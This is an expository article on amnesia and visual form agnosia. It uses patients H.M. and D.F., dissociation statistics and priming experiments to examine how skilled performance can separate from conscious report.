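# Performing a skill without being able to report it: amnesia, visual form agnosia and the format of tests

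## Skill, report and the tests that separate them

Brain surgery left a man known as H.M. unable to form lasting new memories. He still got better at drawing in a mirror over three days, though he did not remember ever having tried it. D.F., a woman who can no longer see shapes, can post a card through a slot even though she cannot describe or match the slot's angle.

Patients like these are few, but they have greatly influenced the study of memory and vision. In each of them, two tests of what looks like the same ability give opposite results. H.M.'s drawings indicated that he had learned something, but his answers to questions about the earlier sessions indicated that he had not. Neuroscientists took such splits as clues to how the brain divides its work, and based theories of separate memory systems and separate visual pathways partly on them. Researchers still disagree about how strongly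 the cases support these theories, often because of details such as what the patient had to do, what the experimenter told them beforehand, and how far below normal a supposedly "normal" score was.

### The two conditions

Anterograde amnesia is severe difficulty in forming new lasting memories of facts and events after brain damage, with intelligence largely spared. Loss of memories from before the damage is called retrograde amnesia, and many patients have some of both. H.M.'s amnesia resulted from the removal of much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides, the inner part of the temporal lobe that contains the hippocampus and the cortex around it. The operation was an experimental attempt to control his seizures, and researchers studied its effect on his memory for five decades, until his death in December 2008 (Squire, 2009, *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*).

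Despite his amnesia, his IQ was above average and his language and perception were normal, according to *The Nature of Amnesia*, a 2013 conference abstract. He could remember a number briefly as well as other people his age could, and he still had memories of his childhood. So he could follow instructions, take part in a test and answer questions about it during the test, but later he had difficulty remembering that it had taken place.

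Visual form agnosia is an inability to perceive the shape, size or orientation of objects by sight, although the person still sees colour, texture and brightness. Agnosia in general is a failure of recognition that poor eyesight, loss of language or loss of memory cannot explain. Some people with visual agnosia can copy a drawing of an anchor accurately without recognising it as an anchor. People with visual form agnosia fail at an earlier stage, because they do not perceive the outline.

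D.F. developed visual form agnosia in 1988, aged 34, when fumes from a badly vented water heater nearly killed her. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, report that she cannot tell a square block from an oblong one with the same surface area, but her vision for colours and textures remains relatively intact. She could therefore guess that an object is an orange from its colour and pitted surface. To prevent such guesses, experimenters test her with plain blocks that differ in length and width but match in colour, texture, weight and surface area.

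### Kinds of memory and kinds of test

Declarative memory is memory for facts and events that a person can consciously recall and state, such as what they ate last night or the capital of Peru. Procedural memory is learning that appears as better performance of a task, whether or not the person remembers learning it. The usual example is riding a bicycle. Riders show that they have learned by staying upright, but most could not explain well how they do it.

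People also acquire the two differently. *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language* gives the common view that declarative learning can take a single exposure, whereas procedural learning is slow and can be detected only through a change in behaviour. Experimenters therefore can't ask a person directly for a procedural memory and have to set the task again and look for fewer errors or a faster time.

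Researchers use these terms inconsistently. "Explicit" and "implicit" memory mean much the same as declarative and nondeclarative memory, and some writers use "procedural" for everything on the nondeclarative side. Squire and Dede (2015), in *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems*, use "nondeclarative" for a mixed collection of habits, skills, simple conditioning and priming. Many experiments on amnesia rely on priming, in which a person processes an item more easily, or is more likely to process it, because they have met it before, whether or not they remember meeting it. For example, a commuter who passes a shop sign with the word "lantern" in the morning may find "lantern" more quickly in the evening's crossword without thinking of the sign.

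These terms classify memories, and a second pair classifies tests. A direct test requires the person to remember a past experience, while an indirect test measures how that experience affects performance on another task. Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a class studied a certain poem two years ago. Asking the pupils would be a direct test. An indirect test would be to have them learn the poem by heart and see whether they do so faster than a class that had never seen it. In the indirect test, the pupils need not know that the teacher is testing their memory of the earlier lessons.

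An old clinical anecdote, retold in *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia*, shows how an experience can affect someone's behaviour even when they can't report it. The Swiss neuropsychiatrist Claparède once shook hands with an amnesic patient while hiding a pin in his palm. The next day she refused his hand but could not recall why. Her refusal is the result of a very informal indirect test of her memory of the handshake, and her failure to explain it is the result of a direct test.

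Declarative memory and other kinds of memory can both affect scores on direct and indirect tests. A pupil who consciously remembers a poem will relearn it faster, so declarative memory can raise the score on an indirect test. On a direct test, someone with no recollection at all may still pick the right answer because it comes to mind a little more easily than the others. Severely amnesic patients are useful to study partly because they have so little declarative memory to help them on an indirect test. If one of them improves anyway, conscious recollection is an unlikely reason.

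### What counts as a report

Here a report is any response meant to express what a person remembers or perceives, including speech, pointing, matching and choosing. If only speech counted, these cases would be much less interesting, because a patient might remember or see perfectly well and just be unable to put it into words.

The patients also fail at reports that require no words. In one of the tests that Whitwell and colleagues describe, D.F. looks at a block and opens her finger and thumb to show how wide it is, but the gap between them bears no relation to the block's width. She also fails when she only has to judge whether two blocks are the same or different. For memory, the nearest equivalent is a recognition test, in which the experimenter shows an item from an earlier session beside a new one and asks the patient to choose the old one. The patient doesn't have to describe or retrieve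 anything, but people with severe amnesia still tend to do badly. H.M. did not even find the mirror-drawing task familiar, according to *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*.

A report can be a movement as well as a spoken answer. When D.F. reaches to pick up a block, her finger and thumb open in proportion to its width. Opening them is part of a skilled action when she does it to grasp the block, but a report when she does it to show an experimenter how wide the block looks. The instructions are therefore an essential part of any such experiment, since the object and the hand may be the same in both conditions.

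Some responses are hard to classify as either skill or report. People with blindsight, who have damage to the earliest visual areas of the cortex, can respond to things in a part of their visual field where they have no experience of seeing. If such a person insists that they are guessing but is right far more often than chance, their choices carry information about the object, but it is unclear whether those choices express anything they perceive.

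### Single and double dissociations

A dissociation is a result in which a patient does much worse on one task than on another, relative to healthy people's scores on both. The comparison is necessary because tasks differ in difficulty. A patient who scores 90 on one test and 50 on another shows no dissociation if healthy people get the same scores.

Even with that comparison in place, a single dissociation is ambiguous. The two tasks may depend on different systems, or the brain injury may have weakened one system that both tasks use, in which case the more demanding task would suffer first. Someone with a sprained ankle, for example, can walk across a room but not run across it, because running puts more load on the same ankle.

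A double dissociation makes that explanation much harder to sustain. It requires another patient with the reverse pattern, who in the example would run well but be unable to walk. Neurologists reasoned this way in the nineteenth century, but the first clear operational definition came only in the 1950s. In vision, some people with optic ataxia, a disorder that follows damage to the parietal lobe, show the reverse of D.F.'s pattern. They reach inaccurately for objects, or open the hand wrongly for them, but perceive the same objects relatively well. Researchers disagree about whether even a double dissociation proves that two separate systems exist.

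### How large a difference counts

Researchers long argued over what dissociations meant but paid far less attention to how to decide whether a patient had one. In *Wanted*, Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003) addressed this second question for the typical study, which compares one patient with a modest number of healthy controls.

The first step is to decide whether the patient has a deficit on a given task. The common method had been to count how many standard deviations the patient fell below the control average and look the result up in the normal distribution (a z score). That treats the average and spread of perhaps ten people as if they were those of the whole population. Crawford and colleagues used the t-distribution instead, which allows for the uncertainty in a small sample. For a patient's score $x$, and $n$ controls with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual form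 of the test is

$$t = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{(n+1)/n}}$$

with $n-1$ degrees of freedom.

In an invented experiment, people post a card through a slot and describe the slot's angle, with each task marked out of 100. Twenty healthy people average 80 on each task, with a standard deviation of 10. At the conventional 5 per cent level (one-tailed, since only poor scores are of interest), a patient has a deficit at about 62 or below. With only five controls and the same average and spread, the patient would have to score below 57. With the z method, the cutoff is about 63.5 in both cases, so it finds deficits too easily when there are few controls.

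The second step is to compare the patient's scores on the two tasks. The older rule for a classical dissociation required a deficit on one task and a score within normal limits on the other. Crawford and colleagues added the requirement that the two scores differ significantly. A strong dissociation requires the same significant difference, but the patient has a deficit on both tasks, and one deficit is far greater than the other.

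How big the gap must be depends on how closely the two tasks go together in healthy people. For tasks on the same scale, with scores $x$ and $y$ and a correlation $r$ between them among the controls, the test is

$$t = \frac{(x-\bar{x})-(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{(s_x^2+s_y^2-2r s_x s_y)(n+1)/n}}$$

If $r$ is 0.5 in the invented experiment, a patient needs a gap of about 22 points (two-tailed, 5 per cent). If healthy people's scores on the two tasks were unrelated, they would often show large gaps too, and the patient would need about 31. The results for four imaginary patients, with $r$ at 0.5, are as follows.

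| Patient | Posting | Describing | Gap | Result under the 2003 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 35 | 43 | Classical dissociation |
| B | 58 | 20 | 38 | Strong dissociation |
| C | 64 | 60 | 4 | No dissociation |
| D | 90 | 65 | 25 | No dissociation |

Patient C shows why the requirement was added. A score of 64 is just inside the normal range and 60 is just outside it, so under the older rule C would have a classical dissociation because of a four-point difference. In the simulations of *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005), the conventional criteria very often led to this kind of error, indicating a dissociation in patients whose deficits on the two tasks were equal.

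Patient D raises the opposite worry. D's gap is larger than one would expect in a healthy person, but neither score is low enough to be a deficit, so the 2003 criteria don't count it as a dissociation. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology*, by Rob McIntosh, proposes that a significant difference between tasks is the only logically necessary criterion, and that D should count. McIntosh points out that comparisons of one person with a small group already have little statistical power, and that each extra condition makes a real dissociation easier to miss. The drawback of the simpler rule is that "dissociation" would no longer imply that the patient is abnormally bad at anything.

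Whitwell and colleagues describe D.F.'s dissociation as strong rather than classical, because her actions are slightly but measurably worse than those of healthy people and her reports are far worse. Popular accounts often present her as blind to shape and normal in action, which would make the dissociation classical.

### Competence, performance and the rest of the task

Statistics can show that two scores differ, but not why. To explain the difference, psychologists often borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what a given test shows of that ability. For example, a tired speaker who loses track of a sentence still knows English grammar.

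Performance on a test can differ from competence, largely because every test has auxiliary task demands, which are things it requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. A written arithmetic problem about trains requires reading, so a child who can divide but reads badly may fail it. A tester can present the same arithmetic without the reading, or test separately whether the child reads well enough.

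D.F. might fail to show the width of a block because she cannot turn a size into a distance between her fingers. To test this, the experimenters asked her to close her eyes and show them a width such as five centimetres, and she was as accurate as people with normal sight. Her failure with the block in front of her is therefore hard to blame on her hand or on a misunderstanding of the request.

Auxiliary demands can also make a success look more like pure skill than it was. H.M. forgot the mirror-drawing task between sessions, but *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* stresses that he received spoken instructions each time he resumed it and could use them while he worked. His improvement was real, but he might have performed differently without the instructions.

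## H.M.: learning to draw in a mirror without remembering the lessons

### The operation and the memory loss

H.M. had minor seizures from age 10 and major ones from age 16. By 27 he could no longer work, and heavy medication did not help. His surgeon, William Scoville of Hartford, Connecticut, had been removing tissue from the medial temporal lobes of severely ill psychiatric patients to try to relieve psychosis. Those patients had relatively few seizures after surgery, and doctors already knew that epileptic attacks could begin in this part of the brain. Scoville therefore offered H.M. the same kind of operation, which *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) called "frankly experimental".

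Scoville operated on H.M. on 1 September 1953. He first recorded from electrodes on and inside both temporal lobes, looking for a single spot where the seizures started. He did not find one, but he still removed tissue from the inner side of both lobes. He estimated that the removal extended 8 centimetres back from the tips of the lobes, which would have included the amygdala and roughly the front two-thirds of the hippocampus.

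Brain scans in the 1990s showed that H.M.'s surgeon had overestimated how much tissue he removed. According to Squire, the removal extended a little more than 5 centimetres and spared most of the cortex towards the back of the medial temporal lobe. It did include cortex beside the front of the hippocampus. Squire thinks this is why H.M.'s amnesia was so severe, since damage to the hippocampus alone causes milder amnesia.

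H.M.'s seizures became less frequent, but his family and doctors noticed the memory loss immediately. He could not recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. Ten months after his family moved a few blocks along the same street, he still knew only the old address. He once ate lunch in front of Brenda Milner, the Montreal psychologist who studied him, and half an hour later he could not name anything he had eaten or remember eating at all. His mother said he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting any better, so nobody had much reason to expect practice to help him with anything.

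When Milner tested H.M. in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. He had been talking to another doctor just before he came into the room, but he denied that anyone had spoken to him. His intelligence had not suffered, as he had scored 104 on an IQ test shortly before the operation and now scored 112.

In *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (1968), Milner, Corkin and Teuber followed H.M. over the next thirteen years and reported his scores from another examination in 1962. The memory quotient in the table comes from a separate set of memory tests and, like IQ, has an average of about 100.

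| Date | IQ | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|
| August 1953, before the operation | 104 | none reported |
| April 1955 | 112 | 67 |
| 1962 | 118 | 64 |

H.M. scored higher on intelligence tests after surgery, but the operation probably did not make him more intelligent. Milner and colleagues suggest that he did better because he had fewer interruptions. Before surgery, he sometimes had as many as 12 small seizures in a two-hour testing session. By 1962 his IQ was 54 points above his memory quotient, so a general mental decline cannot explain his poor memory.

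Scoville and Milner also examined nine other patients with temporal lobe removals of various sizes, and the results gave them further reason to blame the missing tissue. One woman had lost tissue on both sides, but only as far back as the amygdala, and her memory quotient was 125. Every patient whose removal went far enough back to damage the hippocampus and the neighbouring cortex on both sides had some memory impairment. Most of these patients had serious psychiatric illnesses, and three could not complete the tests, so H.M. was by far the clearest case.

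H.M.'s amnesia was severe but not total. After six months of travelling to the same workplace every weekday, he could not describe the place, the job or the route. Yet he could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow he had moved into after the operation and lived in for eight years. In 1968 he recognised President Kennedy's head on a coin and knew that Kennedy had been assassinated. He evidently learned a few new facts after 1953, perhaps when he met them often enough.

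### Tracing the star

Milner published the mirror-drawing result in 1962. She gave H.M. a sheet of paper printed with a five-pointed star inside a slightly larger one. He had to draw a pencil line all the way round between the two outlines while seeing the paper and his hand only in a mirror.

The mirror makes an easy task hard because it reverses some directions. People normally steer a pencil by watching where it is going and correcting it. In the mirror, if the line drifts towards one edge of the track, the movement that looks like the right correction can push the pencil further over the edge. Beginners often get stuck at the points of the star, where the line has to change direction sharply. Even when they work out what is wrong, their hand can still go the wrong way.

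Each trip round the star was one trial, and Milner recorded H.M.'s time and number of errors. According to Squire, H.M. acquired the skill over ten trials and retained it very well across three days of testing. His times and errors fell within each day and from one day to the next, yet each day he failed to recognise the task.

The improvement between days is more informative than the improvement within a day. H.M.'s immediate memory was normal, and Squire mentions that H.M. once retained a three-digit number for 15 minutes by rehearsing it continuously, then forgot the episode when his attention shifted. Within a session, he might have noticed a useful trick on one trial and consciously applied it on the next. But he could hardly have rehearsed the trick overnight, so something else must have preserved the improvement until the next morning.

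Milner's original 1962 report gave no data from healthy people. Comparing H.M.'s scores with his own earlier ones is enough to show that he improved, and his memory was clearly abnormal, since people do not usually forget such an odd task by the next day. The report therefore shows that he could learn a motor skill without remembering the lessons, but it does not show whether he learned as quickly as healthy people or became as accurate.

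Later researchers tested how long the skill lasted. Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory*, a textbook figure based on a 1993 study by John Gabrieli and others, gives H.M.'s average errors over seven trials in each session. He traced the star on three successive days, then after a week, 15 days and nearly a year. He kept the skill over the longest gap. However, studies of other patients have since raised doubts about how fully mirror tracing survives hippocampal damage.

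### Corkin's tests and the comparison with healthy people

In 1968 Suzanne Corkin, a student of Milner's who went on to study H.M. for decades, supplied some of the missing comparisons by reporting his performance on three motor tasks alongside that of healthy volunteers. One was rotary pursuit, in which a person tries to keep a stylus on a metal disc as it circles on a turntable. Most people get considerably better at this after brief training, according to Macmillan's *Pursuit-Rotor Task*. The other two were bimanual tracking, in which H.M. had to follow moving targets with both hands at once, and repetitive tapping.

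H.M. scored lower than the volunteers on these tasks throughout, but he improved steadily over several days of testing. Later work found that he could retain motor learning for as long as a year.

His low scores probably had little to do with his memory. He moved slowly, and scans showed marked shrinkage of his cerebellum, a part of the brain important for coordination. Such shrinkage is a known side effect of phenytoin, which he took for epilepsy. Neurological examinations had also found mild problems with strength and coordination and reduced sensitivity to touch in his hands. Other amnesic patients do not usually have these problems.

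The same problems make it hard to use H.M. as evidence that amnesia leaves motor learning entirely normal. His learning curve may be steep partly because a low starting score left him more room to improve. If his cerebellum learned less well than a healthy one, the curve might instead be too shallow. A group of amnesic patients with healthier hands provides better evidence.

Tranel, Damasio and colleagues compared 28 people who had severe memory problems with 66 healthy people on a version of rotary pursuit. Fifteen of the patients had damage to the medial temporal lobe and 13 to the basal forebrain, an area near the base of the frontal lobes. All 28 learned the task normally. Another patient, Boswell, had damage to both areas and one of the worst declarative memory impairments on record. The researchers followed him for two years and found that he acquired and retained motor skills as well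 as matched controls did.

Practice did not help H.M. with everything. With practice at tracing a maze by touch, he got faster but made as many wrong turns as before. He seems to have got better at moving the stylus without learning the route. Milner and colleagues found that he could retain a little of a maze only when it had few enough turns to fit within his span of immediate memory, and that even then he learned extremely slowly. He also failed to learn the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that researchers had mistaken for a measure of nondeclarative memory. He did, however, get better at recognising incomplete pictures on a second attempt.

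The maze results may also help to explain the jigsaw results. Much of the benefit of repeating a jigsaw comes from remembering where particular pieces go, just as the benefit of repeating a maze comes from remembering the turns. Someone who retained only better hand control would gain little from repeating either.

### The robot arm

In 1998, Reza Shadmehr, Jason Brandt and Corkin published a different kind of motor experiment with H.M. Shadmehr had set up a robot arm in an examination room at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the year before. In *A life without memories* (2013), he recalled that H.M., then 71, sat calmly in front of the machine and avoided touching it until Shadmehr asked him to hold the handle.

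*Towards a computational neuropsychology of action* (Krakauer and Shadmehr, 2007) describes what followed. H.M. could move a cursor on a screen by moving the handle. At first he watched his hand, so the experimenters told him to look at the screen. They then showed him targets and asked him to move the cursor to each one. If he arrived quickly enough, the target exploded. After a few minutes, the robot began to push his hand, driving the cursor off course. With practice, H.M. learned to push back by the right amount.

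The experimenters could check this learning by occasionally switching the force off without warning. On these catch trials H.M. made large errors, called after-effects, because he was bracing against a force that was no longer there. After-effects are a useful measure in an amnesic patient because they don't require the patient to remember the earlier trials, and because nobody would make their own movements worse to please the experimenter.

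H.M. came back from lunch four hours later. He said he had never seen the machine and did not know what it was for. The experimenters pushed the machine's arm out of the way and asked him to sit down. He sat, reached for the handle, pulled it towards him and looked at the screen. When the first targets appeared, he showed strong after-effects from the morning's training.

Krakauer and Shadmehr had expected to keep reminding H.M. of the instructions. He needed no reminders once he had exploded a few targets, and no instructions at his second or third session. On the second day he took the handle unprompted and moved the cursor to the centre of the screen, ready for the targets.

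Their explanation separates three things a person must learn to control a tool: which results are worth having and how much effort they take, how commands to the muscles change what the person sees and feels, and which commands will get the result with the least effort. H.M.'s after-effects are evidence that he had learned how the handle responded to his movements. He also reached for the handle and waited for targets, which suggests that he had kept some sense of what it was for.

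The experiment could not show whether H.M. had learned the best possible commands, because his sessions included catch trials, which made the force uncertain. When the force is certain, the best path to the target is slightly curved, because it is safer to push hard early, while there is still time to correct a mistake. With catch trials the best path is nearly straight, so the experimenters could have learned little from a straight path.

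Krakauer and Shadmehr also offer some untested speculation about why he returned to the task so willingly. The exploding targets reminded him of hunting birds as a boy, and he told them about the gun, the porch and the woods many times over the two days. Corkin had not heard him mention these memories before. They suspect that the explosions were a reward for him and that a plain numerical score might have worked less well. If the robot had given him a shock, they think, he would probably have been reluctant to touch it again, much as Claparède's patient would not shake hands.

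### A wrong account of his own card sorting

H.M. could report nothing about what he had learned in the motor experiments, while on a card-sorting test he gave an incorrect report.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test uses cards that differ in the colour, form and number of their shapes. A person sorts the cards one at a time, and the examiner says only whether each choice is right. If the rule is colour, a card with two red triangles belongs with the other red cards. After ten correct choices in a row, the examiner switches to another rule, such as form, without announcing it. The person has to notice that the old rule no longer works and find the new one.

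Milner and colleagues report that H.M. took the test twice. In 1955 he was having frequent small seizures and finished four of the six stages, but his error score was normal. In 1962 the seizures did not interfere, and he finished all six stages in 84 cards. Since six runs of ten correct choices take 60 cards, he needed only 24 others to find all the rules. He did not remember taking the test in 1955.

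He kept changing his sorting principle during the second test, but at the end he assumed that he had used the same one throughout.

H.M. made unusually few perseverative errors in card sorting, meaning that he rarely kept following a rule after it had stopped being correct. Milner and colleagues thought that his amnesia probably helped, since he quickly forgot each rule once it stopped working. They contrasted him with K.M., who had lost the front part of both frontal lobes. K.M. persisted with old rules to an unusual degree, but his memory for faces was very good. He made only one mistake when picking out 12 faces from a set of 25 after a 90-second delay. H.M. did badly on the same face test and fell to chance when the experimenters distracted him during the delay. The two men show a double dissociation between card sorting and memory for faces.

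H.M. could have made his mistake about the rules even if he was aware of them as he sorted. He needed only the current rule and the examiner's latest answers to place a card correctly, and his immediate memory could hold those. But to describe the whole test, he had to remember rules he had abandoned dozens of cards earlier. He may have remembered only the last rule and thought he had used it throughout.

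The card sorting is weaker evidence for a separate skill memory than the mirror drawing is. H.M. did better in 1962 than in 1955, but he also had fewer seizures, and nothing suggests that he had kept any benefit from the first test. The sorting does show that someone can adjust sensibly to feedback and then sincerely misdescribe how they did it.

### Had H.M. learned a skill?

In 1949, before anyone tested H.M., Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true, and argued that acting skilfully is more than applying facts. His opponents, usually called intellectualists, think knowing how is a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, someone who knows how to swim knows certain truths about ways to swim.

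H.M. looks like a counterexample to intellectualism because he got better at mirror drawing but apparently retained no facts about it. In *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, Bzdak (2008) used amnesia as a counterexample to the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who had defended intellectualism in 2001 largely by analysing the grammar and meaning of sentences about knowing how. Other critics had disputed the linguistics, but Bzdak thought it more straightforward to look for someone who has the know-how but lacks the facts.

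Stanley and the neurologist John Krakauer answered this kind of argument in their 2013 paper *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*. The paper starts from the spoken instructions that H.M. received at every mirror-drawing session and may have needed.

Stanley and Krakauer also cite a 2010 study in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park taught other amnesic patients to use unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could guess by looking at them. The patients' movements improved over several days, but only when the experimenters explained every day what each tool was for and how to use it. Stanley and Krakauer compare the patients to a tennis player who has to be told at every match what a racket is and what the point of the game is, and few people would call such a player skilled.

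On Stanley and Krakauer's account, having a skill requires knowing what to do to begin the activity, and usually a great deal more. An archer knows that one starts by fitting an arrow to the bow, though he may not be able to put this into words, and the account does not require him to. Stanley and Krakauer also credit a punch-drunk boxer with knowledge of a fact when he cannot describe how he fights a left-hander but can demonstrate it and say, "this is how".

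In Stanley and Krakauer's view, H.M. gained motor acuity, meaning that his movements became smoother and less variable. They compare this to the way people get better at judging the angle of a line after practice. These people have not learned any new facts about lines, and Stanley and Krakauer do not regard the improvement as a skill. They conclude that H.M. could not acquire motor skills.

They also point out that skilled people control what they do and can make mistakes on purpose, as a clown does when he trips on cue. Some motor adaptation is not under this kind of control. In an experiment by Pietro Mazzoni and Krakauer, healthy people moved a cursor whose path the computer had rotated 45 degrees anticlockwise. The experimenters told them about the rotation and how to counter it by aiming at the next target clockwise. They hit the right target immediately. But as they continued, their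 movements adapted to the rotation anyway, so they overcorrected and missed by more and more. Many were frustrated and did not realise that they were adapting.

This is good evidence that adaptation can occur without a person wanting it. It is less clear that this counts against H.M. having a skill, because in mirror drawing the adaptation helped him do what he was trying to do. A process that sometimes works against a person's intentions can still be part of a skill when it helps carry them out. A trained pianist, for example, may play the familiar version of a passage while meaning to play a new one.

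The daily instructions are a more serious problem for the usual interpretation, but they cannot explain why H.M. improved. He heard much the same instructions on the first and third days, yet he traced the star much better on the third. A beginner given the same instructions that day would presumably have done worse than he did. H.M. must therefore have retained something from practice that the instructions could not have taught him. Stanley and Krakauer accept this, but disagree with their opponents about whether to call what he retained a skill or only one component of a skill.

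*A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How* argues that intellectualism is implausible as neuropsychology, and also takes up a broader objection about method. Ordinary sentences such as "Ana knows how to swim" may tell philosophers what speakers mean, but not what kind of mental state Ana is in. Science could show that state to be quite unlike knowledge of a fact. This objection weakens the linguistic argument of 2001 more than the argument of 2013, which appeals to experiments on patients. *The intelligent reflex* (2019) lists several philosophers who have discussed H.M. as evidence that knowing how and knowing that are fundamentally separate, so neither side now relies on language alone.

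The robot-arm sessions are more direct evidence against Stanley and Krakauer's 2013 claim that the amnesic patients in these studies could not perform any of the tasks without instruction on each day. Krakauer and Shadmehr had reported six years earlier that H.M. needed no instructions when he returned to the robot, but the 2013 paper does not use this result in its argument.

The strength of this evidence is uncertain. It concerns one man and a simple machine, and the experimenters had not planned to measure the behaviour they noticed. A handle is also an obvious thing to grab. But H.M. had avoided touching the same machine before his first session, so its appearance alone probably did not make him reach for it.

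Stanley and Krakauer could reply that H.M. knew, without being able to say so, that moving the handle would move the cursor. Their view of knowledge leaves room for this, since the boxer's knowledge is also hard to put into words. But then they would have to accept that H.M. could retain new facts about how to begin a task, and their claim that he could not acquire skills depends largely on his being unable to retain such facts. If they instead call the reach a mere habit, they have to explain why a habit can replace the instructions they regard as essential.

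Stanley and Krakauer expect healthy people to improve more than amnesic patients over long practice, because healthy people notice useful facts, such as a better way to hold the tool, and remember them the next day. These experiments do not test that prediction properly. The 28 patients learned rotary pursuit normally, but this is weak evidence against the prediction because there is little to discover about following a disc round a turntable. A difference would be more likely to appear in a craft or a sport, where a learner can keep finding better ways to do things.

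## Amnesic patients given the same cues under different instructions

### H.M. and the incomplete pictures

The motor experiments left open the possibility that amnesia spares only motor skills. In February 1968, Milner and colleagues gave H.M., then 42, a task that required no motor learning. They showed him sketchy drawings of objects and animals, and he said what he thought they were.

The drawings came from a test that the psychologist Gollin devised for children. Each of the 20 drawings had five versions, from a faint outline to a complete picture. H.M. first saw the faintest version of every drawing, for about a second each. He then saw all 20 in a slightly fuller version, and so on until he had named everything. The order changed from round to round, so he could not predict which drawing came next. An hour later, the experimenters repeated the procedure without warning. In between,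 H.M. had a short neurological examination and tried to answer questions about recent events.

He made 21 errors the first time, or about one failed card per drawing. Ten healthy men of about his age averaged 25.5, so his perception was normal. On the retest he made 11 errors, or about one failed card for every two drawings. He could now recognise many of the drawings from less complete versions, although he did not remember taking the test.

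The healthy men's errors fell by 78 per cent on average, and by at least 52 per cent, while H.M.'s fell by 48 per cent. Because people who started badly also tended to gain less, Milner and colleagues also compared H.M. with the four men whose first scores were closest to his. He still improved considerably less than they did.

Milner and colleagues pointed out that the retest was a different task for the healthy men than for H.M. The healthy men could remember many of the names from an hour before, so when they saw a few faint lines they could try out "aeroplane" and see whether it fitted. H.M. had no remembered names to try. Milner and colleagues did not know whether the healthy men would have done better than H.M. without those names, so the retest does not establish that he had kept only part of a normal ability to learn from seeing.

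### Fragmented words and pictures

Milner and colleagues took the idea for this experiment from the British researchers Elizabeth Warrington and Lawrence Weiskrantz. In 1968 they reported that amnesic patients could learn to recognise fragmented drawings of common objects without remembering that they had done the task before. The two researchers also used words with parts of the letters missing. Their patients included people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1.

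In 1970 Warrington and Weiskrantz compared several ways of testing amnesic patients' memory for words. The patients did badly when they had to recall the words or pick them out from others. They did about as well as other people when they saw fragments of the words, or just the first few letters, and had to produce the whole word. Warrington and Weiskrantz suspected that amnesia was largely a problem of retrieval, and that the patients had stored the words but could get at them only with a partial cue.

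Some other researchers who tried letter cues found that patients did as well as controls, while others found them clearly impaired. One likely reason is that someone who has just read a list of words and then sees MOT may take it as a hint about the list or as a word puzzle, and an experimenter can unintentionally encourage either interpretation.

According to Schacter (1993), there was already evidence by the end of the 1970s that amnesic patients could do well on such tasks, occasionally as well as healthy people. But psychologists had long studied conscious recall and recognition, and they turned their attention to other forms of memory only after a run of striking results in the 1980s.

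### One stem, two requests

In 1984 Peter Graf, Larry Squire and George Mandler varied the instructions in a memory test. Participants studied a list of ordinary words, which might include MOTEL. Later they saw three-letter stems such as MOT, which could also begin "mother", "motor" or "motion".

In the cued-recall test, the experimenters told people to use each stem to help them remember a word from the list. In the completion test, they told people to turn each stem into the first word that came to mind. Cued recall is a direct test, as defined earlier, and completion is an indirect one.

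The amnesic patients were impaired at cued recall but completed as many stems with studied words as the control participants. Both tests used the same kind of stem and required a one-word answer, so poor reading or difficulty producing words could not explain the patients' trouble with cued recall. The patients had also taken in the list, because reading it changed which words came to mind.

A completion score needs a baseline because some people will say "motel" whether or not they have just read it. In an invented example, 10% of people complete MOT as "motel" when the word was not on their list, and 45% do when it was. The priming effect is the difference, 35 percentage points, and patients and controls should match on this figure.

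The priming was gone after about two hours in both patients and controls, whereas H.M. retained his mirror-drawing skill for nearly a year. Both abilities survive amnesia, but this difference in duration makes it doubtful that they are the same kind of memory.

It is a little surprising that the patients did worse when they tried to remember, because they could have ignored the request, said whatever word came to mind and scored as well as they did on completion. Some may have done this, in which case their cued-recall scores overstate how much they consciously remembered. Others may have thought of the right word but rejected it because it did not feel like something they had read. When asked to recall, healthy people can check a candidate word against their memory of the list and search that memory for words that did not come to mind at first, but amnesic patients can do little of either.

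Verfaellie, Page and colleagues, in *Impaired Implicit Memory for Gist Information in Amnesia*, found the same contrast with other lists. Amnesic patients' memory for the studied words was normal on stem completion but impaired on cued recall.

The question affects performance with pairs of words as well as word stems. Goshen-Gottstein tested patients on word pairs and asked for quick answers. When patients had to decide whether the letters on the screen formed real words, earlier exposure to a pair helped them as much as it helped controls. When they had to decide whether they had studied the pair, they were severely impaired. They only had to choose between two answers, so having to produce a word can't explain their failure.

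### Mirror reading

In 1980 Neal Cohen and Squire showed that amnesic patients could learn to read mirror-reversed words aloud, a skill that depends mainly on perception. At first most people work out such words almost letter by letter, but with practice they begin to read them at a reasonable speed.

The patients' amnesia had different causes. N.A.'s memory loss followed a stab wound to the base of the brain, others had Korsakoff's syndrome, and a third group had memory problems caused by a course of electroconvulsive therapy for depression. The experimenters timed all of them reading sets of three words over three days, and again about three months later.

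The patients' reading times fell at about the same rate as the controls', and the patients had kept the improvement three months later. This is better evidence of normal learning than H.M.'s mirror drawing, for which Milner had no control data in 1962. The patients also had several kinds of brain damage, so the result did not depend on the peculiarities of one man's operation.

Some of the word sets were new each time and others were repeated. The new sets measured the general skill of reading reversed print, because nobody could have remembered the words from earlier in the experiment. The patients learned normally on these sets. Everyone did better still on the repeated sets, but the controls gained more from the repetition. A person who remembers that "capricious" was in one of the sets can guess it from the first few reversed letters. The patients could make much less use of such memories,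 just as H.M. could make little use of the names of Gollin's drawings.

Moscovitch (1994) similarly distinguishes memory tests of a general skill from tests of the effect of particular items. If Cohen and Squire had used only repeated words, the patients would have appeared to learn the skill poorly, and using only new words would not have shown what the patients had lost.

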